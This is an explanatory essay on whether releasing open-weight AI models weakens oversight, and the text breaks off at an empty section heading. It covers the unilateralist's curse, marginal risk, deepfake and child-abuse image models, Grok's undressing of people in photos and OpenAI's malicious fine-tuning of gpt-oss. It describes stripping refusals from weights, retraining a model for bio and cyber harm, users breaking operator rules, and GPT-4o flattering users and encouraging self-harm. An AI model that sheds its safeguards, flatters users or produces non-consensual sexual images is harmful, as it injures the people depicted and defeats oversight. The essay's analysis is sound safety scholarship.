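# Open-weight AI models and oversight: does wide release create too many deployers with weak safety norms?

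## The argument and the terms it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama series and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Companies, governments and researchers have argued for years over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Much of that dispute is about oversight, the ability of developers, governments or outside critics to see how people use a model and to correct, restrict or stop that use.

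Opponents of wide release say that it gives too many deployers access to powerful models. A deployer is anyone who runs a model, from a cloud company to one person with a home computer, and some will have weak safety norms and nobody watching them. Supporters reply that openness lets far more people inspect and test the models, and that a few closed companies make poor guardians.

### What a release hands over

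Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training produces them and is the expensive part of making a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million in rented computing. Training today's leading models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training, though running a large model still takes hardware and some skill.

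People often call open-weight models open source, which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that sets few conditions. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some, including Meta with its Llama models, also restrict use. These restrictions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

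Closed access also comes in degrees. Some developers offer only a chat window, while others let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without handing over the weights. In all of these cases, unlike in an open-weight release, the developer keeps control of the model.

| Form of oversight | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | The developer can log and scan requests | None by default; a company that runs the model for others can watch its own customers |
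| Filters around the model | The developer runs them on its own servers | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | A private copy has no account to close |
| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end or roll back the service | Download sites can delete their copies; other copies survive |
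| Outside inspection | Testers can question the service and use whatever further access the developer grants | Anyone can examine, alter and test the model itself, usually without its training data |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the fifth row. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform for model files.

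Safeguards are the measures that developers take against harmful use. Some, like monitoring and filters, are outside the model and work only while the developer controls access. Others are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The download includes these refusals, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that anyone with the weights can often undo them easily. The result is a safeguard-stripped model, which the people who modified it usually label "uncensored" or "abliterated" and can share like any other file.

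### The argument in four steps

The case against wide release starts with the number of people who can run the model, which grows from a few companies to anyone who owns or rents suitable hardware.

Next, these deployers differ in how careful they are. Some test models before deploying them, some do not, and a few want to do harm. If a single bad deployment can cause serious damage, overall safety depends heavily on the least careful deployers, and the majority's good conduct does little to make up for them.

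The third step concerns outside critics, meaning the researchers, auditors, journalists and campaign groups who examine AI systems without working for the developer. They can read the safety reports of a handful of firms, test their products and shame them when something goes wrong, but they cannot do this for thousands of deployers, many of whom they will never hear of. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that oversight of open models relies on deployers being transparent, and that malicious ones will not be.

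Last, even a developer that cares a great deal about safety cannot make up the loss, because it can no longer monitor, correct or recall its model once copies are in circulation.

Supporters of openness mostly grant the first and last steps. Kapoor and colleagues see large benefits in open models, but they list broader access and the inability to rescind it or monitor use among the models' distinctive properties. The main disagreement is about the middle steps, namely how much damage the least careful deployers can do with what they have gained, and whether critics lose more insight into deployers than they gain into the model.

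### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He discussed the sharing of code, algorithms and research ideas, and worried mainly about a race to build superintelligent machines. He reasoned that if every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the lead. A leader who paused for six months of safety work would then lose that lead. A large enough pool of competitors will also probably contain at least one team willing to continue without adequate safeguards. Publishing weights goes further than the sharing Bostrom had in mind, because it also gives others the trained model that the computing power and data produced.

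Bostrom added a more general point about technologies that favour attack over defence. If a destructive microorganism became cheap to engineer and very expensive to protect against, the chance that nobody would ever release one would fall as more independent actors gained the technology. He still thought the near-term effects of openness were mostly good, and its long-term effects too complex for a firm verdict.

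The mathematics comes from a different paper. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N agents, each able to take a step that affects everyone. Each agent wants the common good and acts only if she believes the step would do more good than harm. In truth it would do harm, but every agent's estimate contains some random error. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

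1 − (1 − p)^N

which climbs towards certainty as N grows. In their worked case the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging, and with only four agents the chance that somebody acts is already about one half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The trouble is that the most optimistic estimate decides the matter, where the average estimate might have been right. Among their historical examples is Thomas Austin, the grazier who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 after many others who could have done so had not.

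The curse fits the developer's decision to publish weights rather well. If five developers hold comparable models and four of them judge release too dangerous, the fifth can publish anyway, and the restraint of the other four achieves very little. Özcan and colleagues describe the present situation this way, saying that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The curse fits deployers less well because it assumes good intentions, and some deployers have bad ones.

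The curse also doesn't affect everyone in this position. Bostrom and colleagues show that sufficiently rational agents can correct for it without talking to each other, by asking what it would mean if they alone favoured acting. In one version of the model with four agents, each should hold back unless her own estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against people who treat the curse as a flaw in any group of independent agents, however they reason. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, complains that people tend to invoke the idea when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Both warnings are fair, but the correction requires a developer to treat its rivals' reluctance to publish as evidence of danger, and a company that gains customers by publishing has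 a motive to attribute that reluctance to commercial interests instead.

A third source is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which examines whether capable AI agents might seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith argues that once some actors can build such systems, more and more will be able to, and that larger numbers raise the risk of some failure even if most actors are responsible. A few will be overconfident about their own systems, more tolerant of risk, or out of reach of the regulators and courts that restrain the rest. Those who spend less on safety may also advance faster. Carlsmith qualifies this argument in two ways. Responsibility tends to go along with resources and talent, so the least careful actors may also be the least capable. The same abstract reasoning would also lead us to expect disaster in many other industries, including pharmaceuticals,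 where regulation and liability have prevented a race to the bottom. Open-weight release particularly affects the first qualification, because it gives a capable model to people who could not have built one.

### The arithmetic of many deployers

If each deployer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure over some period, and the failures are independent, the formula above gives the chance of at least one failure.

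| Deployers | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and so is the assumption that every deployer is equally careful. If some are less careful than others, a few deployers can account for most of the risk. For example, if 95 deployers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failure and five each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 46 per cent. Removing the five careless deployers would lower it to 9 per cent, while making the other 95 perfect would lower it only to 41 per cent.

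Independence is the assumption most likely to be false. Bengio and colleagues note that those who build on a model inherit its weaknesses, so deployers of one open-weight model share its flaws. In the extreme case, where a failure comes entirely from a defect in the weights, either all 100 deployers fail or none do. The chance of any failure drops from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but the expected number of failures is still one. Correlation therefore makes trouble rarer but larger, and the lower chance is not reassuring if the harm is of a kind that overwhelms hospitals or police forces when it arrives all at once.

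Bostrom thought openness could make failures either more or less correlated, since more developers would build AI systems, but on more similar designs. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce uniformity because deployers customise them, whereas many applications that rely on one closed model will all fail together. Deliberate misuse depends on a person's intentions and has little to do with shared defects, so the version of the sum that assumes independence is closer to the truth for misuse.

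The table also treats every failure as equal, although dangerous medical advice from a company with a hundred million users does more damage than the same advice from a hobbyist with one. Suppose that a failure at any of five large firms would cause 100 units of harm, a failure at any of 100 small deployers would cause one unit, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The small deployers are far more likely to produce a failure somewhere, but their expected harm is 1 unit, against 5 for the firms. This is a strong reply to the argument when harm grows with the number of users, but a weak one when a single capable person is enough to cause the harm, as with an intrusion into a hospital's network or, at the extreme, a biological weapon. The kind of harm a model makes possible therefore matters more than how many people run it.

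For ordinary use of open-weight models, the number of organisations a critic has to watch may be closer to dozens than to thousands. Running a large model is expensive, so many users go instead to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access. These providers know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring. CSET adds that hosting platforms concentrate much of the activity, and that a handful of firms make most of the popular base models. But users choose where they run a model, and someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a provider that keeps logs, so this kind of oversight works best on users who pose little risk.

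Comparing five deployers with a hundred makes closed models look safer than they are, because each of the five serves many customers. Some of those customers are malicious, and some of the malicious ones get past the filters. It is fairer to compare bad actors who face safeguards that sometimes fail with bad actors who face none.

### The case for openness

Much of the case for openness is a response to the third step, the one about critics. Outsiders who have the weights can study a model's internals, repeat an experiment years later, and test versions without the refusals that hinder some research. Closed services allow little of this, and their developers regularly retire the models that published findings depend on. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and AISI says that some of its work requires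 access to weights.

Bostrom argued that outside scrutiny should help safety in particular. A laboratory gets constant feedback about whether its system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so it can fool itself more easily about safety, and outsiders can correct this. He also noted that outsiders may dilute the care of an unusually careful group.

Weights do not show what data went into the training or how people use the model afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues say that weights make some kinds of transparency possible but do not guarantee them. A critic can therefore learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, but may learn less about the open-weight model's users if the closed developer shares its logs.

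A second part of the case for release concerns power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will do for everyone who relies on it, and can change the terms or shut down the service. Open weights let a hospital use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines, and let speakers of a neglected language adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. They spread control over AI, though less widely than enthusiasts suggest, because a few firms still own the chips and data centres. Someone who fears concentrated power more than scattered misuse can accept all four steps of the argument and still prefer release.

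The third strand is defence. Attackers will use AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models they can run on their own networks and adapt to their own systems. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that thirty-two technology companies and industry groups made this case in a joint letter in July 2026, while conceding that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The argument's strength depends on whether defenders can find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them. Much of their head start is the capability lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match a closed one. AISI put that lag at four to seven months in its cybersecurity tests. A well-staffed bank can do a good deal in four months, but a small clinic running old software probably cannot.

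### Marginal risk, and compared with what

Some of this disagreement dissolves once both sides say what they are comparing a release with. Kapoor and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk: the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. To estimate it, they ask an analyst to

1. name the threat and the people behind it,
2. describe the risk that exists without open models,
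3. describe the defences that exist already,
4. give evidence of what open models add,
5. judge how easily defences could adapt, and
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. It stresses that this did not make the six studies wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had made anything worse.

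The method gave opposite results for two kinds of harm. For automated searches for software flaws, the marginal risk in early 2024 was low. Attackers had used such tools for years, the paper found no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the marginal risk was considerable because people could tune an open model to produce a particular person's likeness, the models ran on a laptop or even a phone, and good defences were hard to find. The low rating for software flaws depended on an explicit assumption that better models would not shift the balance between attack and defence. AISI has since recorded some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, so the 2024 rating cannot be assumed to apply to open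 models that match them.

The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a release appears to add before anyone looks at evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur attacker succeeds at some task 5 per cent of the time with a search engine, 8 per cent with existing open models, 9 per cent with a closed service whose filters she has to evade, and 10 per cent with a newly released open model. The new model adds five percentage points compared with the search engine, two compared with existing open models and one compared with the closed service. All three figures are correct, but a developer defending its release will be drawn to the smaller ones and a critic to the largest.

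Measuring against existing open models has another flaw, because every release becomes part of the next one's baseline. If each of five successive models adds two points over the last, each can pass as a minor change, though together they add ten. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can add up to a substantial rise in total risk even when each looked acceptable. A fixed starting date avoids this problem but attributes to the newest model the risk that earlier ones added. The closed-service baseline is only as good as our knowledge of how often closed safeguards fail.

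Marginal risk also cannot settle a decision about release by itself. The framework does not weigh risk against benefit or account for the drawbacks of keeping a model closed, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. But it can turn a general dispute about openness into questions about a particular release. Who gained the ability to deploy the model, and could they already do the same thing by other means? Which forms of oversight disappeared? Were they replaced by checks by hosting platforms and inference providers, tests by outsiders, or law? How much harm followed that would not have happened otherwise, measured from a baseline stated in advance?

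## Image models and sexual deepfakes since 2022

Open-weight image generators reached a mass audience before open-weight chatbots did, so there is a longer record of their misuse. They are also the case where Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released the same year, ran only on the company's servers, with the company's filters. Stable Diffusion also had a filter for sexual images, but users could run the model on their own computers and switch the filter off.

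Users could also adapt the model to their own subjects. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the new ones in a small add-on file. Many add-ons imitate a drawing style. Others reproduce a particular person's likeness, and making one takes only some photographs and a good home computer. The files work offline and are easy to share.

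Fake nudes predate open image models. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe a Reddit forum with over 90,000 subscribers who put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many members moved to a site of their own. The programs of that period took skill to run and produced uneven results. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, regard the open image models of 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" because they opened misuse to people without technical expertise. Some of the older face-swapping programs were also free to download, so open tools were already part of this harm before Stable Diffusion, which mainly made fakes easier to produce and improved their quality.

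### Counting the deepfake models

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted every model there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a photorealistic likeness of a real person. It found 34,439 models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

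The share that targets women comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. They excluded variants with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. Of these, 2,083 depicted an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those depicted a woman.

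| Variants depicting an identifiable person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The gap between the sites may exist partly because Hugging Face's rules required the consent of the people shown and Civitai's did not. The Civitai sample also contained only LoRA add-ons, which are the usual way to reproduce a person's likeness, so a higher share of likeness models would be expected there.

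Flux, released in August 2024, made better pictures than earlier open models and was cheaper to adapt. Uploads to Civitai of models for generating images of celebrities jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. The timing suggests that a new release can add to a harm even when people already have plenty of tools for causing it, though it does not prove that Flux caused the rise.

Models that reproduce a real person's likeness are not always used to make nudes. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an openly pornographic one. But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and mainly checked the sample images on a model's page, so uploaders had good reason to leave sexual terms out of their descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't measure how many images people made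 with the models or include models shared in private groups.

Fairly few accounts, some 2,804, had posted all 34,439 models, and one had posted 975. A moderator trying to cut off the supply would have had a manageable list of accounts, all on one site. Civitai did manage this for depictions of children. It banned photorealistic ones, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company also said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. But it could not stop people from using celebrity models they had already downloaded.

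### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65 per cent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43 per cent of criminal videos made without AI.

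In the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures, IWF analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That is 40 per cent more than the roughly 4,500 found in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). But 2025 was a low year for still images. The two-year total in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies about 7,000 in 2024, so the first half of 2026 nearly matched all of 2024. The IWF adds that its counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Much of the material circulates on encrypted networks, where analysts cannot see it.

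The IWF says open-source systems, its term for downloadable models, remain the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run locally and nobody moderates them. This is its analysts' judgement rather than a count, but Casper and colleagues also name modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for such imagery. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on offer, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. The IWF also thinks the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to that year's surge in videos.

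The same analysts saw offenders warn each other away from hosted services such as Grok Imagine, the image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI. Some forums expelled members who tried to use such services. The offenders feared that a company would keep records and that somebody could trace them. This is good evidence for the monitoring part of the argument, since it shows that the possibility of being watched deters some people. It does not show how many would have given up if no open model had existed. Some would presumably have taken the risk or gone back to older software.

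### Bans, re-uploads and laws

According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The ban came in May 2025, two and a half years after the first celebrity model appeared on the site. Payment processors could put pressure on Civitai because the site needed them. They had much less influence over the uploaders, who mostly weren't motivated by money. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for the celebrity models at about $1,500.

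By July, uploaders had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others used an archive that preserves models after hosting sites delete them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that 98.7 per cent of the sexual models shared there came through this archive. Nearly all had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. Hosting sites had deleted 63 per cent of them at least once, but people could still download them. The study concludes that sites should focus on stopping such models before publication, because deleting them afterwards achieves little.

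Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. In July 2025 the AI news site Transformer sent the company links to models that broke this rule. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the prolific uploaders, according to an update to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

The reporters looked again in June 2026, and Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user with more than a dozen add-ons explicitly intended to produce fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. Most of the uploaders from the 2025 investigation still seemed to have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. The company did not respond to Transformer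 before publication.

People can use some image editors on Hugging Face without downloading them, through web pages called Spaces. In the summer of 2026, the campaign group AI Forensics tested the most prominent of these editors with an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of nine produced a fake nude without the testers trying to get round any safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83 per cent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

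Whoever operates a web page can filter its output, and Hugging Face decides which pages it hosts, so the open weights are not much of an excuse here. In a letter on 30 July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company's chief executive what immediate and long-term steps he would take.

Lawmakers regulated the images first and the tools for making them later. A US federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images when someone reports them, and almost 50 state laws add protections of varying strength. Ding and colleagues point out that several of these state laws punish the "creator" of an image without specifying who that is. It could be the person who typed the prompt, the maker of the add-on or the developer of the underlying model.

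bdnews24 reports that it is now illegal in Britain to adapt or distribute models designed to generate child abuse material. Parliament has also passed a ban on distributing tools for making fake nudes of adults, but Transformer reported in June that the ban was not yet in force. In September the regulator Ofcom (2026) told platforms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes. According to AI Forensics, the European Parliament approved a ban on nudification systems in June, to start on 2 December 2026.

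It is too early to judge the newest of these laws. The earlier measures made the models harder to find on Civitai, which probably deterred some casual users, but there is little sign that overall availability fell. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that a late 2025 search of Civitai and Hugging Face for words commonly associated with abusive models returned more than 29,000 results, though it acknowledges that many of those may be innocent. A February 2026 paper states its conclusion in its title, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*.

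### Grok, a single visible deployer

In December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could use Grok, its built-in xAI chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Ding and colleagues report that Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, many of them in replies to other people's posts. Users did not need to download a model, find an add-on or own a powerful computer. xAI controlled the service throughout and could have refused every request.

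X first responded at the start of January by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom opened an investigation in the second week of the month. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that new restrictions were in place by 17 January, and that Ofcom welcomed them but continued to investigate.

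So critics and a regulator got the company to make a change within weeks, but the change was incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. In October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it.

X's restrictions on Grok, though partial, came faster than any correction involving the open models, and they applied to everyone who used Grok on X. Civitai's ban on models of real people did not remove the copies that users had already downloaded. On this evidence, one visible deployer with weak norms is easier to correct than thousands of hidden ones.

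The comparison is too favorable to closed models in one respect, however. Critics noticed Grok so quickly because it posted its pictures in public. When a closed service delivers the same images in a private chat, outsiders have much less evidence and must rely on the company to check its own logs. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by *Wired* that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis, which caused far less outcry. Grok also shows how much damage one careless company can do by giving a tool to a mass audience, many of whom would never have installed Stable Diffusion.

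Hugging Face is as visible as X, has a published policy, and has received lists of links from journalists, yet a year after the first complaints it was still hosting the same kind of material. It had so far faced mostly bad publicity and a letter from Congress, whereas a regulator had opened a formal case against X and could fine it a tenth of its revenue. Both companies were visible enough to be corrected, but X moved faster, probably in part because of the threat of a fine.

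## OpenAI's gpt-oss: an open release tested for misuse

Civitai and Hugging Face could delete image models but not recall the copies, so a developer that wants its open model to be safe has to do most of the safety work before release. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025, is a good test of how far that work can go. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful, as an attacker might, before release.

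gpt-oss is a pair of language models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

OpenAI planned the release for June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests. Gizmodo quoted his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

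### A deliberately dangerous version

Developers of open models often report how frequently their models refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who ran tests for OpenAI, point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates cover only the published version, which a determined attacker will retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, making it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning.

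The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one much further. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers as it tries different ones, and ran it on the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

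The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while reasoning, and trained it on specialist questions. In early trials, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

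For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles where players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The team compared its fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what people could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

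### The scores

The human scores below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the models.

| Test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Experts: about 20% | The released model refused and scored 0%; the fine-tuned one beat the experts |
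| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' most common answers: 80% | All models scored between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42% | All models scored lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | All models scored lower |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Not measured | The fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3 |
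| Attacks on five simulated computer networks | Not measured | All models scored 0% without hints |

In biology, the fine-tuned model generally scored higher than the three open models and slightly lower than o3. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on hands-on knowledge, but the model card ranks o3 first. The results may differ because the team tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss.

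The extra training barely helped with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed because of problems such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Repeated attempts would help, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. Somebody searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

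### The decision to release, and a baseline that moved

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. However, Wallace and colleagues conceded that it "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

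The comparison was biased against gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and so understated what an attacker could get out of the other three.

But similarity to existing open models is a weak reason for release when each release raises the baseline for the next, and here the baseline rose during testing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, OpenAI added them to the comparison, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned model. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making it any safer. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

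OpenAI guards against a rising baseline with its High threshold, which does not depend on what rivals have published. In August 2025 the threshold and the comparison with rivals both favoured release, so we cannot tell from this case what OpenAI would do with a model that reached High after several other open models had.

Outsiders also cannot check the threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiment alongside SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

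The reviewers improved the test. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test built from procedures that are not online. But OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that, at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between drafts of the paper, but that it kept its conclusions.

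The reviewers did not repeat the experiment either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do so. That is probably true, and it means critics had to take most of the results on trust when the decision was made.

In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that OpenAI decided "without external oversight". This is slightly overstated, given the review, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test, judged the result and controlled what the reviewers could say about it.

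The phrase "worst case" is also too strong. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. The weights will still be available when attackers have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. METR notes that the scenario also left out better-funded organisations. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights for others to build on. Wide release makes this kind of deployer more likely.

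Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that before testing, developers specify the attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' skill, money, organisation and time. This would at least make it obvious which attackers the test left out.

### What followed the release

According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A survey by Casper and colleagues suggests that this was normal. Of the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, only the one for gpt-oss covered tests of tampering with the weights. They caution that a developer may do safety work without reporting it. Even so, OpenAI's precautions could limit the danger only from its own model, and people who wanted an untested model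 of similar ability could soon get one elsewhere.

Özcan and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss appeared with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's test assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, so these versions do not contradict it. They matter more for harms outside biology and cybersecurity, such as fraud and harassment, because OpenAI did not run the same worst-case test for those.

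OpenAI also warned that some deployers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its products. In one of its tests, a user tried to make the model break a rule set by the service's operator. gpt-oss-120b followed the rule 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Deployers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist such attempts better, but those with weak safety norms may not do so.

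### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

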